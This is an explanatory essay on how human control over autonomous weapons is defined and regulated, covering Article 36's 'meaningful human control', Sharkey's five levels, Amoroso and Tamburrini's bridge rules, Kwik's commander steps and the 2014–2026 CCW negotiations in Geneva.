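# Human control of autonomous weapons through explicit rules and through operating routines

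## Two ideas of what keeps a weapon under human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) compares the definitions used by the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the chair of a UN expert group. All three centre on the same two functions, selecting and engaging a target. The weapon selects targets only in a narrow sense, because people decide beforehand what kind of object it may attack and store a description of it, called the target profile. The weapon's computer compares sensor readings with this profile, and the weapon fires if they match. Weapons could already do this in 1980, when the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles, entered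 service. It searches for targets, fires and checks whether it has destroyed them, with no operator input during the engagement. On a plain reading, the Phalanx meets the definition, but many participants in the debate treat such defences separately because they work within tight limits and mostly against munitions.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets but does not fire, and it formally leaves the decision to attack with a person. It still raises a similar worry. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. It is doubtful how far anyone has carried out those duties if a computer found the target and the person in charge had no way to judge the result.

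Most governments accept that people must keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, which means substantial and not merely formal control over decisions to use force. People disagree about what this control requires and where it comes from. Some think it comes from rules that states debate in public and write down, while others think it comes from what engineers, trainers and crews do with the weapons they already have.

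### Where the phrase came from

The phrase was first used to criticise British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". The following month Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, compared that promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described an unmanned aircraft that finds a target and reports to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The ministry reasoned that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly.

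A government could hold both positions at once if "human control" meant only that somebody had set up the mission. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argues that setting parameters cannot be enough, because nobody envisages a weapon without any. The organisation added the word "meaningful", which it said required at least three things. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was identified as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements applied to "individual attacks", so a weapon that moves from one attack to the next without a person assessing each target and its surroundings is no longer under human control, however carefully someone set its parameters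 at the start.

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, mentions earlier references to human control of weapons in a 2010 statement by a group of experts in Berlin and a 2012 Pentagon directive, but credits Article 36 with the phrase "meaningful human control". Timing helped the phrase catch on, because Article 36 published its paper on the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition (*Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, 2013). UNIDIR says the phrase also appealed because diplomats and members of the public could use it without technical knowledge, it did not depend on forecasts about robotics, and it fitted the existing law of war while leaving room for ethics.

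UNIDIR observed in 2014 that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks" after "meaningful human control", so listeners could supply "over weapon systems" or "over critical functions" instead. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) takes the phrase to mean control over the selection and engagement of targets. The difference matters in practice because, if the phrase refers to control over the weapon system, a ministry can argue that careful design and testing are enough, even if nobody looks at any particular target.

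Article 36 deliberately left the content of "meaningful human control" open. Its 2016 background paper, by managing partner Richard Moyes, derives the requirement from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising control in any substantive sense. The threshold must therefore be higher than pressing a button, and "meaningful" is a placeholder for the definition that states have to supply. Moyes considered "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" as substitutes and argued that each would raise the same question. That is a fair answer to the charge of vagueness, but leaving the phrase undefined lets parties with incompatible views all endorse it.

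Many have since disputed what meaningful human control requires. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, objects to each of Article 36's requirements. She argues that the law already demands the information, that requiring a positive human action sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy attractive, and that accountability comes after the attack and so cannot affect how the weapon behaves. Her point about speed is the strongest, but it concerns a drawback of control, and she grants that a positive action would count as control. The point about accountability is weaker, because an officer who expects to answer for a strike may well check more carefully beforehand.

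*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing the term, which it defines as direct oversight of a system's actions and intervention in them. That is stricter than Article 36's own usage, which allowed that an operator might control a ship's anti-missile gun by understanding its sensors and limiting where and for how long it runs. Diplomatic texts have meanwhile moved to other wording. The main forum is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which a Group of Governmental Experts discusses autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a draft that requires "human judgement and control". According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey accepted the draft on the understanding that such references create no legal standard beyond existing law. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate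 on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that US and Russian opposition kept the convention's members from agreeing on a mandate for a treaty in November 2026.

### One crew, seen twice

An invented example illustrates the two conceptions. Three people sit in a shelter beside a missile battery that protects an air base. Their government has a published policy that a human decides on every engagement. Parliament debated the policy, and diplomats cite it abroad. Under the standing order that applies it to the battery, the engagement officer may authorise a launch only after two independent sources have confirmed that the approaching object is hostile and the officer has checked that no civilian aircraft is in the sector.

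One night an object appears on the radar. The software compares its speed, height and heading with stored profiles, labels it a missile and recommends a launch. The crew has twelve seconds to decide, counted down on a screen. The operator reads the label aloud. The officer glances at a second display, which cannot provide independent confirmation because it uses the same radar, and does not phone air traffic control because the call would take half a minute. With four seconds left, the officer presses "approve". Everyone in the crew believes they have done their job well. Their instructors taught them this sequence over hundreds of simulated raids, and examiners graded them on speed. In those raids the label was nearly always right, and a late approval meant losing the base.

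Deliberative regulation means setting the standard of control by public argument and stating it in explicit rules, such as a treaty, a directive or a policy. Someone with this outlook judges the crew by its orders and will find a breach, because the officer used one source when the order required two. Perhaps the order was badly drafted, since nobody can carry it out in twelve seconds. In that case the ministry should rewrite it or forbid the use of the battery where civilian aircraft fly. Either way, the written rule sets the standard of control, and the remedy is a better rule or better enforcement.

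Someone who starts from the operating routine, meaning what a crew or staff learns in training and regularly does with a weapon, sees the same twelve seconds differently. Every battery in this imagined force works the same way, and the force's instructors, examiners and officers all regard a glance at the label and a prompt approval as competent work. They share a norm, which is a group's understanding of what conduct is appropriate, whether or not it is law. More specifically, it is a procedural norm, a standard that arises from what works or is efficient rather than from a stated principle. On this view, the standard of control in force at the battery is a check of one source lasting a few seconds, whatever the ministry has published.

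Real air defence crews face a version of this problem. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts use a five-step scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. On the top step, people deliberate about a specific target before any attack. On the second, they choose from a list of targets that a program suggests. On the third, the program selects the target and a person must approve the attack. On the fourth, the program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack. On the lowest, the program selects and attacks without human involvement. Bode and Watts argue that approval can be reduced to a time-limited veto when an air defence system runs at machine speed. The invented officer formally had to approve the launch, but in practice it was the expected outcome and the officer's only real choice was whether to stop it.

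Time pressure and automation bias both weaken the officer's control over the decision. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and hundreds of correct labels in training would encourage it. The two problems need different remedies, because extra seconds do little for an officer who has stopped looking for errors, and a sceptical officer with no time still cannot check the output. Bode (2026), in *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, calls the result "nominal human control": people appear to perform legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to do so.

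### Verbal and non-verbal practices

The contrast between the two conceptions owes much to Bode, a scholar of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark. In the abstract of a lecture for the Asser Institute, *Which practices shape norms?* (2021), she distinguished two ways norms emerge, depending on whether they are driven mainly by "verbal or non-verbal practices". The verbal process is the Geneva talks, where states debate whether to make meaningful human control a binding norm. The non-verbal practices are designing weapons with autonomous features, training personnel for them and using them. Bode argued that these practices have, over time, made a diminished form of human control seem appropriate and "normal", and that participants in the talks have validated it by ignoring it or, less often, by approving of it, without examining what it involves.

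*Meaningful human control*, a conference abstract from June 2021, makes the same argument in slightly different words. It describes the practices as "non-deliberative or non-verbalised" and says that decades of operating air defence systems have shaped "an emerging, silent norm". In the journal article *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, Bode (2023) instead uses the pair of labels in the title, which are less vivid but harder to misread.

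A non-verbal practice, in the sense used here, is a patterned way of designing, training for or operating weapons that reflects an understanding of proper control without publicly stating it. The invented crew talks throughout the engagement, and a manual may set out every step, but no minister or general says openly that eight seconds and one radar are enough and then has to defend the claim. Written documents can exist without being public. Article 36 pointed out in 2013 that Britain reviewed the legality of new weapons but did not publish the reviews, and that its rules of engagement were confidential. Bode and Huelss (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality*, stress that states develop and use these weapons under international humanitarian law, which leaves them considerable room to judge what is appropriate.

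"Deliberative" is also awkward because it has two uses in this literature. Bode and Watts write of operators who cannot exercise "deliberative control" over a fast weapon, and of "deliberative attempts" to put meaningful human control into law. In operator deliberation, an individual consciously weighs a particular attack before or during it. In public deliberation, states and other parties argue openly about what the rule should be. Either can occur without the other. States could debate openly for years and then adopt a treaty that lets a ship's gun fire with no one considering the individual target. A crew might habitually argue over each doubtful radar track until it has an answer, even if its government has never said anything about human control.

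When Bode and Watts say that routines set standards, they do not mean that the standards are good. They define norms as understandings of appropriateness that often hold only for a particular group in a particular context, and they call the norm they find in air defence "deeply problematic". To show that a routine has set a standard, a researcher needs evidence that people treat the usual way of working as the proper way, for instance that instructors teach it and examiners reward it. Whether the standard is good depends on other things, such as how many airliners the crew would mistake for missiles. A routine may be stricter than the rule, as when a crew telephones the nearest airport before every exercise although no order requires it.

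People who accept that routines set standards can still want written rules, and may want them more. Bode and Watts, for example, ask states to write into international law that an operator must understand how the targeting system works and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation at hand, and be able to question the machine's choice of target instead of trusting it too readily.

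## Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal to state human control as rules

Daniele Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science and technology, have proposed a detailed form of deliberative regulation for autonomous weapons. States would negotiate a treaty with rules that determine how much a person must do before a given weapon may fire. They published an early version of the proposal in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), to which both belong, and revised it in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). Both versions start from the reasons people give for wanting human control and derive the operator's duties from them.

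### What the operator is there to do

One reason is that machines make mistakes a person would catch. Such mistakes can breach international humanitarian law, which also obliges attackers to take all feasible precautions against harming civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want the operator to be a "fail-safe actor" who stops a malfunctioning weapon before it harms civilians. They cite tests in which researchers deliberately fooled image-recognition software into classifying school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had suggested that robots might obey the law of war better than soldiers do, since they feel no fear or anger. Amoroso and Tamburrini are willing to suppose that weapons will outperform soldiers on average, but they argue that a weapon will still sometimes make a disastrous error that an attentive person would have prevented. Their model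 for the operator is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. The argument is sound but limited, because an operator can also overrule a machine that is right, and only evidence can show which happens more often.

The operator must also be someone a court can hold responsible. To convict a person of a war crime, prosecutors have to prove intent or knowledge. If a weapon picks its own target and hits a hospital, the commander can say that nobody could have foreseen it, and the programmers, the manufacturer and the officials who reviewed the weapon can each say they played only a small part. The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks a conscientious commander avoids this problem by releasing such a weapon only where she knows that the conditions for permissible killing are met, and that she is to blame if she releases it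 elsewhere. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that she can know this only if the battlefield is as she believes it to be, and that she cannot be confident of that in a crowded, fast-changing area. They also deny that it would be enough for the state to pay for the damage, because compensation does not replace punishment.

The third reason is human dignity, which on their view requires a moral agent to take any decision that affects a person's life, body or property. They follow the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who finds it disrespectful that nobody has decided whether the target should live or die when a weapon launches an attack by itself. Burri compares the weapon to a lion, which does not disrespect its prey by hunting it. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the comparison reduces a decision to kill to a check on whether the target is legitimate. This reply is unlikely to persuade anyone who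 does not already share Sparrow's intuition. The dignity argument also has little force against a gun that shoots only at missiles, which carry no people, and this is one reason Amoroso and Tamburrini do not want the same rule for every weapon.

### Five levels of supervision

Amoroso and Tamburrini express how much a person must do with a five-step scale, which Bode and Watts also use. It comes from Sharkey's chapter *Staying in the loop* (2016). When Sharkey presented the scale to diplomats in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), he tied it to psychology's distinction between automatic and deliberative reasoning. Automatic reasoning is fast and suits routine tasks such as riding a bicycle. Deliberative reasoning is slow and needs attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it.

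Sharkey thinks automatic reasoning is dangerous in targeting because operators who rely on it suppress doubt, accept suggestions and ignore whatever is out of view. An operator who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for a fighter and not look around to see that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. Sharkey therefore judges each level of control by whether it lets the operator deliberate.

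At level 1, the operator deliberates about the target before any attack. Sharkey considers this level ideal, as long as the operator has a full picture of the target area at the time, enough time to weigh the target's importance and the likely harm to others, and a quick way to abort.

At Level 2, the operator chooses from the program's list of targets. This could be acceptable if the operator deliberates about the options. Ranking the list makes deliberation less likely, because people tend to take the top item.

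Sharkey rejects level 3, where a person must approve the program's single choice. He cites an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Operators whose role was to approve the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when a recommendation was wrong.

Sharkey also rejects level 4, the time-limited veto, because the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, whereas the legal presumption is in favour of protecting civilians. He completely rules out level 5, which has no human involvement.

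Amoroso and Tamburrini keep Sharkey's numbering and describe their changes as slight. Their level 4 has a person who supervises the weapon and "retains the power to override its choices", but it does not mention restricted time for a veto. The time available largely determines whether the supervisor can really use the veto, so the new wording leaves out what worried Sharkey most. They also disagree with him about which levels are acceptable, since they allow levels 3 and 4 in some circumstances.

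### Which weapon gets which level

Amoroso and Tamburrini think any single standard for all weapons will be either too loose or too strict. The Dutch government held that commanders exercise control when they plan an attack, which leaves them unable to respond if civilians appear while the weapon is still searching. The legal scholar Thompson Chengeta wanted a person to make every decision to kill in real time, with weapons having no autonomy in selecting targets. That could outlaw shipboard guns and rocket defences that hardly anyone objects to.

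Their alternative is a set of "bridge rules" in if-then form. The "if" part describes the weapon's task and target, the setting, and how the weapon works. For example, it specifies whether the mission is defensive, whether planners chose the target beforehand, whether people are in or near it, and whether the weapon loiters, learns or operates in a swarm. The "then" part sets the level of human control. The default is level 1 or 2 unless states have agreed on an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini compare this default to the precautionary principle in environmental law, under which uncertainty about a serious harm is a reason for restraint.

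| Situation | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed exception applies | 1 or 2 | Caution where the weapon's behaviour is uncertain |
| People chose the target during planning | 3 | The operator need only confirm that nothing relevant has changed |
| The targets are people or crewed vehicles, in a setting without civilians such as the high seas or a desert | 3 | A person can still check for anyone wounded or surrendering |
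| The weapon only defends against objects such as shells and missiles | 4 | Supervision can suffice because no person is a target |
| The weapon loiters, learns or swarms | Towards 1 or 2 | Its behaviour is harder to predict |

Amoroso and Tamburrini treat level 5 as incompatible with meaningful human control, unless people limit the area and time so tightly that they are still choosing the target. For example, the missiles in a salvo may divide a line of tanks among themselves, but the attack counts as level 1 if a person ordered the destruction of that particular line. They would not exempt the British Brimstone missile when it is in the mode that searches for targets inside a "kill box" drawn by the operator. They note that an earlier version, which had only this mode, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person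 select the target with a laser.

Under these rules, a ship's anti-missile gun such as the Phalanx needs only level 4 control on the open sea, which means a sailor must watch it and be able to stop it. Level 4 is enough because the gun's task is defensive, its targets have nobody aboard, the setting is simple, and the gun neither loiters nor learns. If the ship enters a strait with helicopters and airliners overhead, the setting may no longer fit the exception, in which case the default would apply. No sailor could pick targets by hand with a missile seconds away, so the captain would have to switch off the automatic mode or break the rule. States could prevent this with a narrower exception, for instance one limited to objects that fly faster than any airliner. The exception also depends on what the gun is for, but a gun built to attack only missiles can still mistake a crewed aircraft for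 one, as real air defence systems have done.

The rules give a different result for an armed drone that circles over a town for hours, looking for enemy vehicles with software trained on images. The drone is used offensively, it finds its targets during the flight, the vehicles have people in them, and civilians live all around. These factors all point to the default, which requires the operator to choose the target, alone or from a list, and not merely approve a single suggestion. If the same drone flies the next day to destroy an ammunition store that planners have already chosen, level 3 could be enough, with the operator confirming that no civilians have moved in next door. The required level therefore depends on how the drone is used and can change from one mission to the next.

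The rules distinguish choosing a target from approving one, but the difference can be small in practice. If the software lists three vehicles and two are plainly buses, it has in effect picked the target, and an operator nominally at level 2 is working at level 3. The default also has a military drawback, because a drone that needs a person to choose its target cannot attack once the enemy jams its radio link. A government that expects jamming therefore has a strong reason to refuse the treaty.

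### Kwik's steps for commanders

Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme centres on a person's part in the final moments before an attack. Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar, focuses more on what a commander does beforehand. For *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), he collected statements about human control made by states, organisations and scholars between 2013 and 2021, looked for what they had in common, and arranged the results in the order a commander would need them. His central figure is the "Deployer", the person who decides to use the weapon in a particular operation.

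The Deployer begins with awareness, which means understanding the weapon, the place where it will operate and how each will affect the other. Kwik repeats a well-known story about a neural network that seemed to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones but had learned to tell cloudy skies from sunny ones. A commander who knew only the network's test score would have trusted it. The next step is weaponeering, the military term for choosing the means of attack, when the Deployer may decide not to use the autonomous weapon.

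If the Deployer goes ahead, context control limits what the weapon can do. The Deployer can restrict the types of target, the area and the time, close a road to civilian traffic, or keep a live link through which someone can intervene. Predictability comes from awareness and context control together, so a commander who understands a weapon poorly can partly make up for it by setting tighter limits. Finally, someone who knew the risks and still sent an unsuitable weapon, or failed to restrict it, can be held accountable because they had both the knowledge and the causal role that a court would look for.

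Under Kwik's steps, the commander of the drone over the town would have to ask whether the software had worked in similar streets and weather, how an enemy might deceive it, and whether a ground patrol would be a better choice. Assigning a level of control does not require these questions. The two schemes could also give different results. Kwik found that some of his sources insisted on a live link while others denied that the law requires one, so he included it with a warning that it is in dispute. If the sceptics are right, a commander who confines the drone to an evacuated district for an hour might have it under control with nobody watching. Amoroso and Tamburrini would normally disagree, because they rarely consider limits set in advance to be enough.

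Kwik's method explains some of this caution. He gave every statement equal weight and built on what most of them shared, which is a good way to find common ground but cannot show that the common ground is enough. He is also too confident that his framework closes the gap in accountability. It does so when a commander is reckless, but if a careful commander completes every step and the weapon still hits a clinic for a reason nobody could have foreseen, the commander still lacks the knowledge that a conviction requires. Kwik might call that an accident and not a crime, but Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person present partly to make such cases rarer.

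### What a level on paper leaves out

A written standard has advantages over an operating routine. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, a state that wants an exception must notify the others, word the exception as a rule and give ethical and legal reasons for it. Nobody had to defend the eight-second check in the invented missile battery this way. Common rules would also bind every party equally. Amoroso and Tamburrini fear that national weapons reviews, in which each state judges its own weapons, would apply different criteria in different countries, and that a government could later approve a weapon it had rejected.

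Outsiders can also compare an order or a control panel with the treaty to see whether the weapon needs a human command to fire. It is harder to check whether the crew could switch that requirement off in wartime. The 2021 article calls for verification procedures but does not describe any.

These advantages depend on the level meaning the same thing in use as it does in the treaty. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) criticises the belief that authorising an attack enables a person to judge whether it is lawful, and argues that this belief has helped decision-support systems spread. An inspector who read the invented battery's order and saw its "approve" button would record level 3, although in practice the officer had only a short time to veto. The norm that Bode and Watts find in air defence weakens such a rule before states have agreed on it.

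Amoroso, Tamburrini and the lawyer Diego Mauri examined the causes of this problem in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (2026), which deals with decision-support systems. Sometimes the situation itself leaves little time. For example, a nuclear missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. Some people hope that AI will give leaders longer to think by detecting launches sooner, but checking its warnings could use up the minutes saved, because even a highly accurate system may raise a false alarm.

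In other cases superiors create the shortage of time by pressing staff to keep pace with the software, as news reports have alleged about Israeli targeting in Gaza. Staff also have reason to agree with the software, because they take the blame personally if they override it and are wrong, but can blame the software if they follow it. More time would not remove that incentive.

Amoroso and Tamburrini could reply that they never meant a level to be sufficient on its own. Their 2019 report also required weapons to show operators information in a form people can understand and to explain why the software suggests a target. Training had to cover the weapon's limits and automation bias. They called a weapon that failed the design requirements incompatible with meaningful human control, whatever its level. The invented battery fails by that standard, despite the level stated in its papers. The 2026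 chapter adds that commanders should divide responsibility clearly. It also urges states to put all these measures in a treaty or, failing that, in national doctrine and military manuals, and to restrain the race to fight at the speed of AI.

Rules can regulate how operators work as well as the buttons they use. A treaty could require a minimum time for approval, or forbid armies to grade operators on how many targets they approve. To find out whether such a rule worked, somebody would still have to watch crews at work, for example by inserting false labels into an exercise and counting how many the operators rejected. Supporters of written rules therefore need the kind of evidence that researchers gather when they study operating routines.

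The reply is weakest for the anti-missile gun, which Amoroso and Tamburrini use as their model of an acceptable exception. In a footnote to the 2019 report, they concede that a sudden attack, or one with many missiles at once, may require a response faster than any person can give. They suggest a special regime for such weapons, with a display that colours incoming objects by how closely they match known projectiles. The display may help a sailor notice a change, but the sailor still cannot react in time to stop a shot that the gun fires within a fraction of a second. For that shot, human control consists of earlier decisions about how to build the gun, where to point it and when to switch it on. Kwik's framework covers where a commander points the gun and when the crew switches it on, but not how engineers build it. Such control resembles the control by planning that Amoroso and Tamburrini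 found too permissive when the Dutch government proposed it for weapons in general.

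## The Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules would need a treaty, and states have mainly looked for one in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They adopted the convention in 1980 as a framework to which they could add protocols, each covering one kind of weapon. It now has five, including a ban on blinding lasers and, most recently, a 2003 protocol on explosives left behind by war. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

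### From discussion to a draft text

The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) for this purpose in 2017. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* that earlier groups of this kind had done preparatory work for new treaties. By early 2023, the GGE's only tangible result was a set of eleven guiding principles, which states agreed on in 2019 and which are not legally binding. One principle concerns the interaction between people and machines but does not specify how much a person must do.

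In 2023 the parties gave the group the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In diplomacy, an "instrument" can be anything from a treaty to voluntary guidelines. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text", a draft that he revised over three years as delegations commented on it.

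An early draft, from November 2024, prohibited the use of weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement" (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). Campaigners would have preferred "meaningful human control". "Context-appropriate" lets the required control vary with the situation, and the chair asked delegations whether it also meant that people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*).

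The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), dated 18 December, drops the 2024 prohibition on using these weapons without context-appropriate human judgement and control. It states instead that such control "is needed to ensure" that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. This makes control a means of complying with the law. A government that used a weapon without such control would have broken the 2024 rule even if the weapon hit only lawful targets. Under the 2025 wording, it could argue that its control must have been sufficient because the attack was lawful.

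### What control the draft would require

The December draft lists measures that states "should" use to ensure control. A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses whether its use meets the legal obligations. Those in charge must be able to anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of attacks it can make by itself. The weapon must not be able to change its mission significantly, for example by learning in flight, without human intervention. People must be able to deactivate it in time "and/or" it must have a mechanism that destroys or disables it. Other clauses call for realistic testing, understandable displays, training in the weapon's limits and measures against automation bias.

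Most of these measures resemble what Kwik calls context control, the limits a commander sets before an attack. The draft lets states decide almost everything that Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels would specify, including whether a person chooses or approves each target, whether anybody watches the weapon, and how long a supervisor has to object. It gives no figures for area or duration. Because of its "and/or" wording, it even allows a weapon that nobody can call back, as long as the weapon eventually disables itself.

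The two standards would treat the armed drone that circles over a town very differently. Amoroso and Tamburrini would normally require an operator to choose each vehicle the drone attacks. Under the December draft, a commander could restrict the drone to military vehicles, a few streets and two hours, have a human assess the legality of the mission, and then let the drone find its own targets. The commander's control over the effects would depend on how well anyone could predict who would drive through those streets.

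The draft's clauses on training and automation bias are the most relevant to the operating routine of the hypothetical missile crew, whose instructors rewarded speed. A government that followed these clauses would have to address that training. But the draft asks governments to reduce automation bias only "as much as possible" and sets no minimum time for checking a target, so an outsider could hardly tell whether a government had done enough.

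### The last week of drafting

The group held its final session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch, in its statement to the session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), urged delegates to keep the control measures and to put the word "human" before both "judgment" and "control".

On the Thursday the chair circulated a shorter draft. He had removed a paragraph from the December version under which states would refrain from making or transferring weapons they could not use lawfully. According to the transcript published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he did so because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Switzerland called what remained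 a minimum and warned that further deletions would endanger the whole package.

On the last day, the United States and Russia also forced out several safeguards, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. Tan's Chinese summary of the same investigation, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that the delegations removed demands for predictable and reliable operation and for attention to ethics. They did so in a closed meeting, with the cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

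The Post relied on three informed people and on documents. Statements at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, support its account. Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations introduced at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. France said that limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission were among the matters still missing.

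The report that all parties accepted on 4 September still calls for control. Italy described this as control that people exercise "directly or indirectly", which resolves the chair's earlier question in favour of governments that rely on planning. On the last day Turkey referred to "control and human judgment" throughout the text. In that phrase "human" modifies only "judgment", which Human Rights Watch had wanted to avoid, and a government might argue that software can supply some of the control.

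The definition of the weapons came out broader. According to the United Nations transcript of that day, In den Bosch said that a weapon's capability, not its intended purpose, decides whether it counts. An attack falls outside the definition if people have picked out a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat a line of tanks the same way. If people name only a class of targets and the weapon finds members of that class, the definition applies. It would therefore seem to cover a ship's anti-missile gun in automatic mode, although states may still agree to exclude some types. Bode found that delegates have mostly ignored how crews operate such guns.

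### Who should decide what control means

No major government in Geneva defends weapons without any human control. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, but that states should decide on its forms and methods for themselves. It sees no convincing argument for new restrictions and expects autonomous weapons to reduce war's harm to civilians.

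Bode and colleagues found much the same position in Russia's earlier statements, but they also found it inconsistent. Russian delegates called autonomous weapons a speculative matter for the future and wanted existing systems kept out of the debate, yet they cited experience with existing systems as proof of the benefits. Bode and colleagues also doubt that Russia's use of precise weapons protects civilians. In July 2022 Russian officials said that precise missiles had struck a meeting of Ukrainian officers in Vinnytsia. The missiles hit a residential area and killed more than 20 civilians. The strike is evidence about Russia's conduct more than about autonomy, but it weakens an argument that depends on states trusting each other's judgement.

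The United States also holds that existing law applies and, as Jurist reports, prefers voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Its main reason is that the right amount of human judgement depends on the situation. In a 2018 working paper, it said there was no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level" of judgement for every context, and American delegates have cited the Phalanx and the Aegis, a naval air defence system, as models of appropriate practice. Bode and colleagues think this flexible wording, which comes from the Pentagon's directive, helps Washington influence the international debate without limiting its own weapons programmes. The American argument and this criticism can both be right, though Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules also vary the supervision with the situation.

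At the preparatory meeting, the American delegation praised the September text and asked for several more years of expert work. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law to these weapons. Such exchanges could reveal some operating routines, though each government would choose what to disclose.

China has supported a legal ban, but in 2018 it defined the weapons to be banned by five essential features, one of which is that nobody can stop them once they have started. Read literally, this definition would exclude any weapon with an off switch. Bode and colleagues attribute China's support mainly to fear that more advanced rivals will gain an advantage, and note that China is itself developing weapons that operate with little human involvement. Their comparison suggests that the three powers disagree about a treaty but share an interest in keeping their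 own programmes outside it.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama want a binding protocol. Austria argued in September that states need legal clarity, because "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. It also said that another mandate only to discuss would settle nothing. Panama proposed that the group should meet for at most five days if it has no mandate to negotiate. Supporters of a protocol also argue that those who wrote the existing laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind.

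The ICRC also wants a treaty, and wants it to include more than the draft did even before the final cuts. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not endanger civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them. It would allow autonomous weapons to attack only those objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning, but it may be carrying civilians again by the afternoon, and a weapon that recognises buses cannot detect who is aboard.

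### Whether the law already requires human control

Humanitarian law does not explicitly state a duty of human control. The case for an implied duty starts from the principle, repeated in the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". Before an attack, somebody must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Nobody can do this without foreseeing what the weapon will hit, so whoever launches it must have enough control to foresee and limit its effects. The ICRC similarly describes the draft's ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects as an application of the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

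One can accept that only people bear legal duties and still reject the conclusion. On this view, the law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions, but leaves them free to choose how. Turkey's statement on the last day fits this view. It said that the references to control set no new standard and should not be read as requiring constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It added that the "must" clauses bind each state only as far as its existing obligations go. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty with the most detailed rules on attacks.

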